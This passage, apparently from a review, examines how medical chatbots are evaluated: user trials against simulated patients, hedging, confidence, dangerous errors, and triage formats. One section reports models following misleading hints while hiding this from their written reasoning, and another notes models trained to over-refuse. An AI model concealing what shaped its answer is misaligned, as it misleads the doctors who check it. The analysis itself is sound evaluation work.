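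The models' ranking also changed from one stage to the next. When tested without users, Llama 3 was the best at naming conditions and Command R+ was the worst. In conversations with users, Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often, but its users listed the fewest relevant conditions in their answers. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they give little reason to expect the model that does best alone to help people most.

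### Why simulated patients didn't predict the result

Testing with people takes more effort than running a benchmark, so researchers often have a second model play the patient. Bean and colleagues also tried this, using GPT-4o. They gave it each scenario and told it to act as a patient without medical knowledge, use everyday language and not invent symptoms. GPT-4o then had ten conversations per scenario with each of the three chatbots, 300 in total.

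The simulated patients chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. The simulation therefore reproduced a little over half of the loss in naming conditions and none of the loss in choosing a course of action.

The simulated patients were also too alike, probably because the same model played all of them from the same text. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. Real users differed in which details they thought worth mentioning, and in the headache scenario those differences determined whether the advice was safe.

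The simulations predicted real users' results poorly. When the simulated patients did 10 points better on the course of action in one scenario than in another, real users did only about 2 to 3 points better. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between simulated and real results. These estimates are very imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, and the team tried only one simulator. A simulator that forgets details or misreads answers might predict better. The trial is stronger evidence that its simulated patients made the chatbots look too good than that simulation can never work.

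Exam questions were no better at predicting how users would do. The researchers selected 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

Developers still rely on simulated patients. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) reports that a chatbot followed medical flowcharts correctly 99.10% of the time in 37,200 tests with simulated conversations. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (November 2026) has human evaluators score triage tools on 40 cases, but a language model plays the patient who answers the tools' questions. Such tests are useful for finding faults in the software, but given the Oxford results, a high score on them is weak evidence that real patients would go to the right place for care.

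### What users do with a hedge

When the Oxford team asked participants to explain their choices, one said that "the AI seemed pretty confident". A chatbot that expressed doubt might have made that person more careful, but it might also have made others less likely to follow good advice.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested both possibilities. They asked 404 people in the US eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers from an invented AI search engine, which were right for four questions and wrong for four. One of these three groups saw plain answers. In the other two, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but..."). Everyone could also look things up.

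People who saw answers without hedges agreed with the system 80.9% of the time and got 63.9% of the questions right. With first-person hedges, agreement fell to 74.8% and accuracy rose to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects (77.6% and 67.9%) that were not statistically significant. The group without AI was the most accurate, at 74.2%, probably because nearly all of them searched the internet, while few of the people who saw AI answers did.

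The next table shows the percentage of questions that participants answered correctly, depending on whether the system was right and whether it hedged.

| Type of hedge | System right, plain | System right, hedged | System wrong, plain | System wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person | 92.2 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 52.0 |
| Impersonal | 94.8 | 83.1 | 32.8 | 48.0 |

Hedging helped people reject wrong answers, but it also made them reject some right ones. The first-person hedge lowered users' accuracy by 3.0 points when the system was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the system was wrong. If those effects held for other systems, adding this hedge at random would raise users' accuracy only when more than about 26% of the system's answers were wrong (3.0/11.4). For the impersonal hedge, the figure is about 43%. With a system that is right 95% of the time, adding the first-person hedge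 at random would leave users with about two fewer correct answers per 100 hedged answers.

These figures come from an exploratory analysis, so the thresholds are rough. The hedging groups also did no worse overall than the plain-answer group on the questions the system got right, possibly because an answer without a hedge looks more trustworthy when others have one. Still, a developer can't assume the benefit Kim and colleagues found would carry over to an accurate chatbot, because their system was wrong half the time. A hedge that leads someone to doubt correct advice to call an ambulance would also do much more harm than one that leads to a wrong answer in a quiz.

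Participants who saw AI answers reported using the linked sources for about two thirds of the questions, but clicked on a link for only about a third.

### What people think a model knows

A hedge should help more if it appears mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied this with 301 people in the US, using academic exam questions and trivia instead of medical advice. Participants read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal probabilities, which users don't normally see.

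Those internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones reasonably well, with an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78, depending on the model. Participants' estimates had an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.60, little better than guessing. On the exam questions, participants mostly erred by believing the model too often. The models' ordinary explanations didn't convey the useful information about reliability that the internal probabilities contained.

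Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Rubrics tend to reward longer replies, so a developer who trains a health chatbot for a high rubric score could make users trust it more than its accuracy justifies.

The researchers then had the models write versions of each explanation that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure. They kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, to simulate a chatbot that hedges when it is unsure. Participants' estimates became better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

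However, their own answers to the exam questions didn't become more accurate. Kim and colleagues did find an improvement, probably because their participants could act on their doubts. Participants could search the internet, and the questions were yes-or-no, so anyone who distrusted one answer had only one other to choose. A person who doubts one of four answers to a physics question, and knows little physics, has no good way to choose among the other three. A hedge in medical advice is therefore likely to help most when it comes with a next step, such as a number to call or a symptom to watch for.

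Two experiments from 2026 are less encouraging about general warnings and displays of confidence. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), people who saw a warning about the risks of using AI for health information trusted language models less on every measure (p < .001 for each), but there was no significant difference in how confident they were in their decisions about whether to rely on the AI (p = .227). This doesn't necessarily mean the warnings failed, since a person can be confident in a decision to check an answer, but lower trust alone doesn't show that the warnings improved decisions.

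*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes how people used displays of a model's uncertainty when they answered medical questions. Many checked the answers even without such a display, perhaps because the interface made the tools for checking prominent. Some who saw the display complained that they couldn't tell where the values came from, or that the stated certainty didn't match the quality of the answers, while others trusted the AI regardless.

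### Whether newer models would do better

The usual objection to the Oxford trial is that its models are old. GPT-4o, for example, came out in 2024. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but doubt that users would get better results. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a GP from the Oxford team replies that studies of newer versions in triage suggest the same problems remain.

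Studies of models alone can only partly support that reply, because they involve no users and so cannot show how much of a model's advice reaches them. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* tested 22 versions, up to GPT-5.2, on real cases and found that average accuracy had stayed roughly constant. The form of a test also affects the result, which is the subject of a separate dispute about forced-choice triage questions.

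Newer models show signs of progress on the first of the two losses. OpenAI's physician reviewers found that GPT-5.5 Instant less often failed to ask for context it needed, although asking was still the weakest area for most models in the InclusionMed runs. Current models may also be less sensitive to wording. *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026) reports this for register, the style of language in which patients describe their symptoms, based on 115,200 calls to eight models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. But each message in that study came with a history of the illness, so it didn't test what happens when a patient leaves out a symptom such as a stiff neck.

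Fixing the first loss might not be enough. In the Oxford trial, users named a relevant condition at most half as often as the chatbots mentioned one. Suppose a new model asked all the right questions and mentioned a relevant condition in 95% of cases, but users still named one only half as often. They would name one in about 48% of cases, almost the same as the control group's 47%. To beat a search engine, the model would also have to make its advice easier to use, for example by suggesting fewer conditions and identifying the most likely one.

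One example suggests that this second problem has persisted beyond GPT-4o, though a single reply can't show how common it is. *CARE-Bench* (2026) includes a reply from ChatGPT-5.5, recorded in May 2026, that has relevant medical content but doesn't make it easy for a layperson to see what to do now.

### Whether user trials are too slow

Another objection is that trials take so long that their results are out of date when they appear, but a developer with the scenarios ready could run a trial like the Oxford one before each major release. The Oxford paper came out in February 2026, almost 16 months after the last participant had finished, and most of that delay came from analysis and publication. Collecting the data took less than eight weeks, from 21 August to 14 October 2024, and paying the 1,298 participants £2.25 each cost about £2,900.

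Trials like this also have limits, because the participants were reading about someone else's symptoms. A person with real chest pain is more frightened, has more reason to pay attention, and knows things about their own body that no scenario includes. These differences could make real users do better or worse than the volunteers did.

Studies with real patients have started, though on a small scale. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), physicians at one hospital watched every conversation and never had to stop one on safety grounds set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. Google's parent company funded the study. With only 98 conversations, the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3%, and there was no comparison group. Having a physician watch also removes much of the risk that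 worries the Oxford team, which is that patients will misunderstand the advice when they are alone with it.

A much larger trial could test whether the gap has narrowed. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, had 6,360 participants, according to its registry entry. Each participant read one of 48 short cases and answered without help, then answered again after using either DeepSeek or a search engine, so the researchers can measure how much each person improved. The entry marks the trial as completed but gives no results.

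The trial's rules for excluding participants could favour the chatbot. The researchers drop anyone in the search group who finished in under three minutes and anyone in the DeepSeek group who finished in under six. If hurried people give worse answers, the stricter limit removes more of them from the DeepSeek group. The trial also used DeepSeek v3 and r1, which are well behind current models.

No published trial yet seems to have compared members of the public who use a current general chatbot with a control group who do not. It is therefore still unknown whether the gap between the medical information models can provide and what users take away has narrowed since 2024.

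## Whether more accurate models make fewer dangerous errors

OpenAI expects more accurate models to be safer too. The NOHARM researchers agree that accuracy helps, but they expect equally accurate models to differ in how much harm they could do. Both could be partly right, because a model that makes fewer errors overall will usually make fewer dangerous ones, even if its remaining errors are no milder.

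Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, and 8 of the wrong answers could seriously hurt a patient. A more accurate model gets only 10 wrong. If 4 of those are dangerous, dangerous errors have also halved and still make up 40% of all errors. If 7 are dangerous, patients have gained little from the 10-point rise in accuracy. If 9 are dangerous, the second model makes more dangerous errors than the first, despite being more accurate. Researchers have to know how dangerous each wrong answer is to find out which of these happens in practice.

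### Labelling the wrong answers

Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, did this for radiology. Their benchmark, RadSaFE-200, has 200 text-based multiple-choice questions with 865 answer options in all. Before any model was given the questions, a radiologist labeled an option high-risk if acting on it could plausibly cause meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement. The radiologist gave 289 options this label, and 138 questions have at least one high-risk option.

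One question describes a newborn with an underdeveloped right lung and an abnormal blood vessel beside the heart. The right answer is scimitar syndrome, a malformation of the lung's veins. Two of the wrong options are high-risk because choosing them would lead to a different operation or an urgent surgical assessment. The third is an overlapping condition, and choosing it would not by itself change the treatment.

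Wind and colleagues call their method SaFE-Scale, for Safety-Focused Evaluation of Scaling. They gave the questions to 34 models that anyone can download, ranging from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each model answered every question under six conditions, for a total of 40,800 combinations:

- Closed-book: the question and its options only
- Clean evidence: a short explanation by the radiologist, who knew the right answer
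- Conflict evidence: the same explanation plus one distracting sentence
- Standard retrieval: passages from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference
- Agentic retrieval: a report by an AI system that broke the question into parts, searched Radiopaedia for each and summarised what it found
- Maximum context: as much retrieved text as the model could take in

### Measuring confidence by asking again

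The researchers also wanted to know whether the models were sure of their dangerous answers. They didn't ask for a confidence score. Instead they put the same question to a model 20 times (fewer for three very large models), with some randomness in how it chose its words, and looked at how much the answers varied:

confidence = 1 − H / log(m + 1), where H = −Σ p × log p

Here m is the number of options, p is the share of the repeats that gave a particular answer, and the extra 1 allows for replies with no valid answer. H is the entropy, which is zero when all the answers agree and grows as they spread out. For a question with four options, the formula gives these values:

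| Votes for each answer in 20 repeats | Confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1.00 |
| 19 and 1 | 0.88 |
| 18 and 2 | just under 0.80 |
| 12, 5 and 3 | 0.42 |

Wind and colleagues define dangerous overconfidence as cases where the most frequent answer is wrong and risky and the confidence is at least 0.80. With four options and 20 repeats, that confidence requires at least 19 of the answers to agree.

This measures consistency, and a model that has learned a false fact will repeat it consistently. The randomness setting (a temperature of 0.7) also makes models look a little surer than they are. A model that assigns an 80% probability to one letter and 20% to another would choose the first about 88% of the time at that setting. Because the prompt told the models to reply with only a letter, they could not express doubt to a user.

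### Fewer errors, but not milder ones

The table gives averages over the 34 models. The third column of figures, calculated from the first two, is the percentage of errors that were high-risk. The others are percentages of all questions.

| Condition | Accuracy | High-risk errors | High-risk share of errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 73.5 | 12.0 | 45 | 8.0 |
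| Clean evidence | 94.1 | 2.6 | 44 | 1.6 |
| Conflict evidence | 92.5 | 3.5 | 47 | 2.3 |
| Standard retrieval | 76.0 | 9.6 | 40 | 5.7 |
| Agentic retrieval | 78.1 | 10.3 | 47 | 8.0 |
| Maximum context | 74.0 | 10.6 | 41 | 6.0 |

Clean evidence cut both total errors and high-risk errors by 78%. The models became much safer only because they were right more often. The errors that remained were as likely to be high-risk as before.

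The share of errors that are high-risk stays between 40% and 47% in every condition. If a model picked a wrong option at random on every question, about 45% of its errors would be high-risk. The comparison is rough, because real errors cluster on hard questions, but it suggests that the models didn't avoid the dangerous options when they didn't know the answer, though a careful doctor might well have.

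In Wind and colleagues' averages for the six conditions, those with higher accuracy almost always had fewer high-risk errors (a correlation of −0.99). This doesn't fit very well with their conclusion that safety "did not track accuracy scaling". Most of the correlation comes from the large gap between the two conditions with the radiologist's explanation and the other four. Among those four, which differ by less than 5 points in accuracy, the correlation is only about −0.6.

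The distracting sentence raised high-risk errors by about a third, only slightly more than it raised errors overall. Accuracy fell from 94.1% to 92.5%, which means that errors of all kinds rose by 27%. The researchers stress the contrast between the rise in high-risk errors and the 1.6-point fall in accuracy, but the contrast is much smaller when one counts errors instead of right answers.

The researchers acknowledge that the clean evidence could not be used in a deployed system. For example, one question asks which statement about treating blocked leg arteries reflects current guidelines. The correct option is that patients should take two anti-clotting drugs after a stent, and the explanation supplied with the question says nearly the same thing. The gain from 73.5% to 94.1% therefore shows how much a model improves when it receives almost exactly the sentence it needs. Real retrieval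 produced only a small part of that gain.

### When retrieval made models surer of their mistakes

The best evidence that higher accuracy doesn't always bring greater safety comes from comparing the two kinds of retrieval. Agentic retrieval was more accurate than standard retrieval (78.1% against 76.0%), but it also produced more high-risk errors (10.3% against 9.6%) and clearly more dangerous overconfidence (8.0% against 5.7%). Compared with no retrieval, it raised accuracy by almost 5 points but left the overall rate of dangerous overconfidence unchanged. That rate fell in 14 of the 34 models and rose in 18.

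The reason is probably that models follow a tidy report whether or not it points to the right answer. The researchers gave all the models the same report for each question. On one chest question, 18% of the models made a high-risk error with standard retrieval, and all of them did with the agentic report. On a head and neck question, the share fell from 53% with standard retrieval to zero with the agentic report.

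This makes the comparison less certain than one might expect from a test of 34 models. Three questions on which the agentic reports did badly add 1.1 points to the average rate of high-risk errors, which is more than the 0.7-point difference between the two methods. Testing another 34 models with the same reports wouldn't help, since they would probably make errors on the same three questions. The difference in dangerous overconfidence is larger, at between four and five questions per model, and is harder to attribute to a few bad reports.

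Filling the context with retrieved text hardly changed accuracy, but high-risk errors fell from 12.0% to 10.6%. Part of that fall may not be real, because the scoring counts a reply with no valid answer as wrong but never as high-risk. A model that failed to choose an option because of the extra text would have appeared safer.

### Comparing models instead of conditions

So far we have compared ways of running the same models. OpenAI's view is about better models, and the most useful figures for assessing it come from nine models that Wind and colleagues used in a separate experiment on voting. The table gives the nine models' closed-book results, with the same columns as before.

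| Model | Accuracy | High-risk errors | High-risk share of errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.4 | 5.5 | 47 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 86.9 | 5.0 | 38 | 5.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 86.4 | 6.5 | 48 | 4.5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 82.9 | 7.5 | 44 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.9 | 8.0 | 40 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.9 | 9.0 | 45 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 78.9 | 9.0 | 43 | 5.0 |
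| Llama 3 8B | 70.1 | 14.0 | 47 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68.9 | 13.5 | 43 | 6.0 |

More accurate models made fewer high-risk errors, with a correlation of −0.98, which supports OpenAI's position. The correlation between accuracy and dangerous overconfidence was weaker, at −0.56. Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B had the same accuracy and nearly the same number of high-risk errors, but Qwen was confidently and dangerously wrong on 6 of the 200 questions and Llama on 16.

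The researchers argue that how a hospital runs a model matters more than which model it picks. In their analysis, the condition explains 45% of the variation in high-risk errors and the model's family (Qwen, Llama and so on) explains 8%. Good evidence helps a great deal, but the analysis doesn't show that the choice of model matters little, for two reasons. A family can include both very small and very large models, and the differences between them are part of the remaining variation, about 43%. Two of the six conditions also supply something close to the answer.

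### Why agreement is a poor safeguard

Average confidence was only slightly lower on high-risk errors than on correct answers. In the closed-book condition, it was 94.9 out of 100 on correct answers and 87.8 on high-risk errors. With agentic retrieval, it was 96.8 and 93.0. With gaps this small, it would be hard for a hospital to catch dangerous errors by repeating each question and holding back the answers that varied.

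The rates of dangerous overconfidence suggest that a filter would miss many high-risk errors, although averages this close don't prove that it would fail. In the closed-book condition, a cut-off of 0.80 would have let through about two thirds of the high-risk errors (8.0 of 12.0). Raising the cut-off to 0.95, which only unanimous answers can reach, would have helped little, because 7.5% of all answers were high-risk errors that the model gave every time.

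Taking the most frequent of the repeated answers didn't help much either. In eight models tested without extra evidence, it raised accuracy from 79.3% to 80.0% and lowered high-risk errors from 9.4% to 9.1%. Voting among three different models did no better on average than using the best of the three alone. One group combined DeepSeek-R1 with two other large models and was right 85.5% of the time, less often than DeepSeek-R1 alone. In about half of that group's errors, all three models had chosen the same wrong option, so a doctor who trusted their agreement would have been misled.

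In the closed-book condition, 15 of the 200 questions account for nearly half of all high-risk errors. On the worst of them, 33 of the 34 models chose a high-risk option. A new model that answered those 15 correctly would look much safer with only a modest rise in accuracy. High-risk rates therefore depend heavily on which questions are in the test.

### How much the labels matter

A second radiologist labelled all 865 options without seeing the first one's labels. The first marked 33% of the options as high-risk and the second marked 69%, and their agreement was low (kappa 0.29). The second gave the same label to 269 of the 289 options the first had marked as high-risk, so they disagreed mostly about options that only the second marked as high-risk.

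By the second radiologist's standard, up to 90% of the wrong options are high-risk. Nearly every error would then be high-risk, so accuracy and safety would rise together almost by definition. They can diverge only if the labeller judges many wrong answers harmless. The first radiologist was board-certified and more experienced, which is a reason to prefer those labels, but neither set has been checked against patient outcomes.

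Multiple-choice questions also can't measure omitted recommendations, the most common kind of severe error in NOHARM, because the model only picks one option from a list. SaFE-Scale measures wrong choices, so its results may not apply to omissions.

### When safety and effectiveness have separate scores

*A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs illuminating safety and effectiveness* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses written answers instead. Its benchmark, CSEDB (the Clinical Safety-Effectiveness Dual-Track Benchmark), has 2,069 open questions from 26 medical departments. Its 17 safety measures include spotting life-threatening symptoms and lethal drug interactions, and its 13 effectiveness measures include diagnosing common diseases and planning follow-up. Another model grades the answers by rules that specialists wrote.

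Six models from 2025 averaged 54.7% on safety and 62.3% on effectiveness. Five of the six scored lower on safety than on effectiveness, and the researchers conclude that safety consistently lags behind effectiveness. The exception was MedGPT, a specialised medical model, which scored 91.2% on safety and 86.1% on effectiveness. Medlinker makes MedGPT and employs several of the researchers, including the first author.

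The lag may be a product of the scoring. According to the published list of measures, 15 of the 17 safety measures are pass or fail, while 10 of the 13 effectiveness measures give partial credit. An answer that covers two thirds of what it should can earn 67% on a measure with partial credit and nothing on a pass-or-fail one. An earlier version of the paper, *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025), lists each model's score on every measure, so it is possible to compare like with like. These are simple averages over the six models:

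| Type of scoring | Safety | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit | 71% (2 measures) | 64% (10 measures) |
| Pass or fail | 56% (15 measures) | 51% (3 measures) |

Within each type of scoring, the models did slightly better on safety. Two of the four averages rest on very few measures, so this doesn't prove that the models are better on safety, but it removes most of the reason to think they are worse. The type of scoring also affects the paper's finding that scores were 13.3% lower in high-risk scenarios, because every measure in the two highest risk levels is pass or fail.

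CSEDB is better evidence on whether models that do well on one track also do well on the other. The models' average scores on the two tracks are almost perfectly correlated (0.99). The correlation is still 0.99 without Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose results are so poor (10% on diagnosing common diseases) that something may have gone wrong in the test. The same grader scores both tracks, so some of the correlation could come from its bias toward certain kinds of answers, though three other graders ranked the models in the same or nearly the same order.

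Wang and colleagues also found that more structured instructions could make the same model safer. On 60 cases kept aside for testing, the instructions they wrote significantly raised DeepSeek-R1's safety score. Its effectiveness score also rose, but not by enough to rule out chance. The radiologist's explanations in SaFE-Scale likewise changed how dangerous the answers were without changing the model.

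### Resistance to misleading hints

In *MedOmni-45°* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, the more accurate models tended to be less safe. The study gave seven models 1,804 medical multiple-choice questions, first plain and then with hints that favoured another option. For example, the user might suggest an answer, or the prompt might refer to an answer the model supposedly gave before.

Performance in this study is accuracy without a hint. Safety combines how often the model resists the hint with faithfulness, which is whether a model that follows the hint discloses this in its written reasoning. The researchers plot safety against performance and draw a diagonal at 45°, where the two are equal. None of the seven models reached the line. QwQ-32B came closest, at 43.81°, and was also the least accurate. Across the models, the correlation between performance and safety was −0.53.

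That is weak evidence of a trade-off. With seven models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.92 to 0.37, so the true correlation could be positive. The models' accuracy also ranged only from 78.2% to 82.8%.

The diagonal has no special meaning either, because the two scores measure different things. Gentler hints would move every model toward or past it. A model with 50% accuracy and 60% safety would be past the diagonal, while a model with 80% accuracy and 75% safety would not, even though the second model is better on both scores.

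The two parts of the safety score also give different results for GPT-4o, the most accurate model. GPT-4o and o4-mini-high resisted the hints about 10 percentage points more often than the open models did. But GPT-4o's faithfulness was only 20% to 30%, which lowered its safety score. Hidden reasoning is a problem for a doctor who wants to check an answer. But patients are hurt by wrong answers, and GPT-4o did well on resistance to hints, the part of the score closest to measuring that harm.

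Other studies that find safety lagging behind accuracy also define safety broadly. An early one was MedGuard, a 2024 benchmark of 1,000 questions on truthfulness, resilience, fairness, robustness and privacy. According to Wind and colleagues, models did badly on these even when their accuracy approached or exceeded that of physicians. Knowing more medicine would not obviously make a model better at protecting privacy. *MEDIC* (2024), a framework that tests clinical models on several kinds of task, reports that models trained to refuse many requests are often bad at finding factual errors in clinical documents, although refusing and finding errors both count as safety.

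### What would settle it

The evidence mostly supports OpenAI on the narrower question of errors that could hurt a patient. In both SaFE-Scale and CSEDB, the more accurate models were nearly always the safer ones. But greater accuracy doesn't always bring greater safety. Retrieval can raise accuracy without changing the number of confident, dangerous errors, and one model can make more than twice as many of these errors as another with the same accuracy. NOHARM's moderate correlations between safety and general ability are consistent with this, although the two scores come from different tests.

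None of these results is strong evidence about the best current models. Wind and colleagues tested only models that a hospital can run on its own computers, and the models in the other two studies date from 2025 or earlier. The relationship between accuracy and dangerous errors could change at higher accuracy. If the last errors to disappear are the obscure ones, they may be harmless, or they may involve rare emergencies that look like something ordinary.

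A better test would run current frontier models, with and without retrieval, on one set of realistic cases for which several physicians had labeled the harm in each possible error. Accuracy and harm would then be measured on the same answers. If OpenAI is right, severe errors should fall at least as fast as errors in general from one generation of models to the next. If severe errors make up a growing share of the total, or if equally accurate models differ widely in how many severe errors they make, buyers would need a separate harm score.

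The set would have to be large, because on 200 questions a model with a true high-risk rate of 5% could easily score anywhere from 2% to 8%. Researchers would need roughly 3,800 cases per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between severe errors in 3% of cases and in 2%, at the usual 5% significance level. They would need fewer if both models answered the same cases. NOHARM has far fewer cases, even counting its variants.

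## Missed emergencies against false alarms in triage advice

A developer can nearly always reduce missed emergencies by having a model send more people to hospital, so the rates of missed emergencies and false alarms mean little unless they are reported together. The best-known test of a chatbot's triage advice found high rates of both.

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, the part of ChatGPT meant for health questions, in January 2026, within days of its launch. They wrote 60 vignettes (short written cases) based on 30 scenarios from 21 fields of medicine. Each scenario had one version with only symptoms and history and another that added data such as laboratory results and vital signs. They entered each vignette 16 times, for a total of 960 responses, varying the patient's race and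 gender, whether family or friends played the symptoms down, and whether something made it hard to get care.

Three physicians used clinical guidelines to assign each vignette to one of four levels:

- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

For half of the vignettes, the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The table covers the other half, which have one right answer.

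| Right level | Vignettes | Responses | Correct (%) | Not urgent enough (%) | Too urgent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 128 | 35.2 | – | 64.8 |
| B | 8 | 128 | 93.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| C | 10 | 160 | 76.9 | 1.2 | 21.9 |
| D | 4 | 64 | 48.4 | 51.6 | – |

ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies and over-triaged 65% of the cases in which the patient could have stayed at home. More cautious advice would reduce the first error but increase the second, so a misplaced threshold can't fully explain both. Ramaswamy and colleagues think the model tends to choose the middle urgency levels, perhaps because very mild and very urgent cases are rarer in its training data.

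The 65% includes any advice above level A, even a suggestion to see a doctor in a few weeks. Of the 83 over-triaged responses, 31 came from one scenario, a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding, and it isn't obvious that seeing a doctor about that would be a mistake. The chatbot over-triaged in 95% of the level A responses without test results, compared with 34% of those with them. Most people at home have no test results, so the 95% figure is closer to their situation.

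### The four vignettes behind the 52%

The 64 emergency responses came from two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

| Vignette | Under-triaged |
|---|---|
| Asthma attack, with data | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| DKA, with data | 5 of 16 |
| DKA, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. Without it, the miss rate would be 16% (5 of 32). Ramaswamy and colleagues later tested four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the main artery), and ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Adding those to the original 64 would lower the miss rate to 17%. The 52% therefore mostly reflects one asthma patient. The 16 variants add little information because they rarely changed the advice.

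Still, the asthma failure looks serious. The patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with data, carbon dioxide was building up in the patient's blood, a sign that breathing may soon fail. ChatGPT Health mentioned this sign in an explanation but recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

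Summaries of the study mostly left out how few emergencies it covered. Mount Sinai, the researchers' own institution, reports in *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) that the tool under-triaged more than half of the cases that needed emergency care but did well on textbook emergencies. Lin's summary for family doctors, *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, gives the under-triage rate of 52% without that qualification. Neither mentions that the emergency cases came from only four vignettes.

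### When relatives play symptoms down

Remarks from family or friends affected recommendations in the borderline cases, where physicians accepted two triage levels. The recommendation differed from that for the plain version in 13.3% of responses with such a remark and 3.3% of those without.

The evidence that a relative's dismissive remark could lead the chatbot to miss an emergency is weak. Only 21 of the 40 changes were toward less urgent care, and only 3 of the 480 borderline responses fell below the lower acceptable level. In urgent cases with one right answer, under-triage was slightly less common with the remark (13.4% against 17.9%), but this difference could easily be chance. The remarks seem to have made borderline advice less stable without making it much less urgent.

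The study also examined a banner that links users to a suicide crisis line. Across seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, it appeared in 41 of 224 responses. Ramaswamy and colleagues describe the pattern as inverted, because the banner appeared in 23 of 32 responses about a patient who had no method in mind but in only 16 of 96 about patients who did. However, it appeared in only 2 of 96 responses for the other three scenarios without a method. Overall, it appeared in 20% of responses for scenarios without a method and 17% for those with one. The banner was unreliable, but it didn't consistently appear less often for patients at higher risk.

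### The same cases in four formats

The researchers' exam-like prompt told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to pick one letter, even if it would normally ask a question first. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much this format mattered. The Macquarie University group ran the plain version of all 60 vignettes through six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They used the original wording and a rewrite in a patient's voice, and had the models answer each with a letter or in free text. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 also converted all the free-text answers, including their own, to letters.

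| Wording | Answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes (%) | Under-triaged, four emergencies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8 | 17 |
| Original | Free text | 80.6 | 35 |
| Patient's voice | Free text | 78.7 | 50 |
| Patient's voice | Letter | 84.4 | 21 |

Overall accuracy varied by less than 6 percentage points, while under-triage of the emergencies ranged from 17% to 50%. A developer who changed the format could therefore see almost the same accuracy and miss that the measured rate of missed emergencies had nearly tripled.

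The six models answered only the plain versions. On those, ChatGPT Health missed one of the four emergencies (25%), and its overall accuracy of 80.0% was close to theirs, so the 17% doesn't show that the six models were much safer. The researchers couldn't test ChatGPT Health themselves because it wasn't available in Australia.

The largest effect of format came from a separate experiment with the group's own asthma case. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter, and in all 25 when it answered in free text. GPT-5.2 went from 4 runs to 25 and Gemini 3 Flash from 6 to 25, while two Claude models recommended it in all 25 runs with both formats. But free text had the opposite effect on the original asthma vignette without data. The six models chose the emergency department in 4 of 12 runs with the original prompt and in none of 12 when they answered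 the patient's version in free text. So a model that picks the wrong letter would not always give better advice in free text. The group argued in an earlier version of the paper that natural conversation fixes poor triage performance, but has withdrawn that as a general claim.

### Why conditional advice is hard to score

The free-text answers that counted as misses were all graded level C. For the DKA vignette without data, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, to see someone today, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The scale has no level for "today", which falls between C and D. Graders had to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so they often chose C.

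A patient who followed this advice would probably have ended up in the right place. The vignette omits the readings, but an otherwise identical version gives the patient's glucose as 320 mg/dL, which is high. A patient who checked and found that reading would have gone to the emergency department, as would one without a meter. A patient with the same symptoms but normal readings would have seen a doctor that day. A model that must answer with a single letter can't give both recommendations, so it has to guess the reading.

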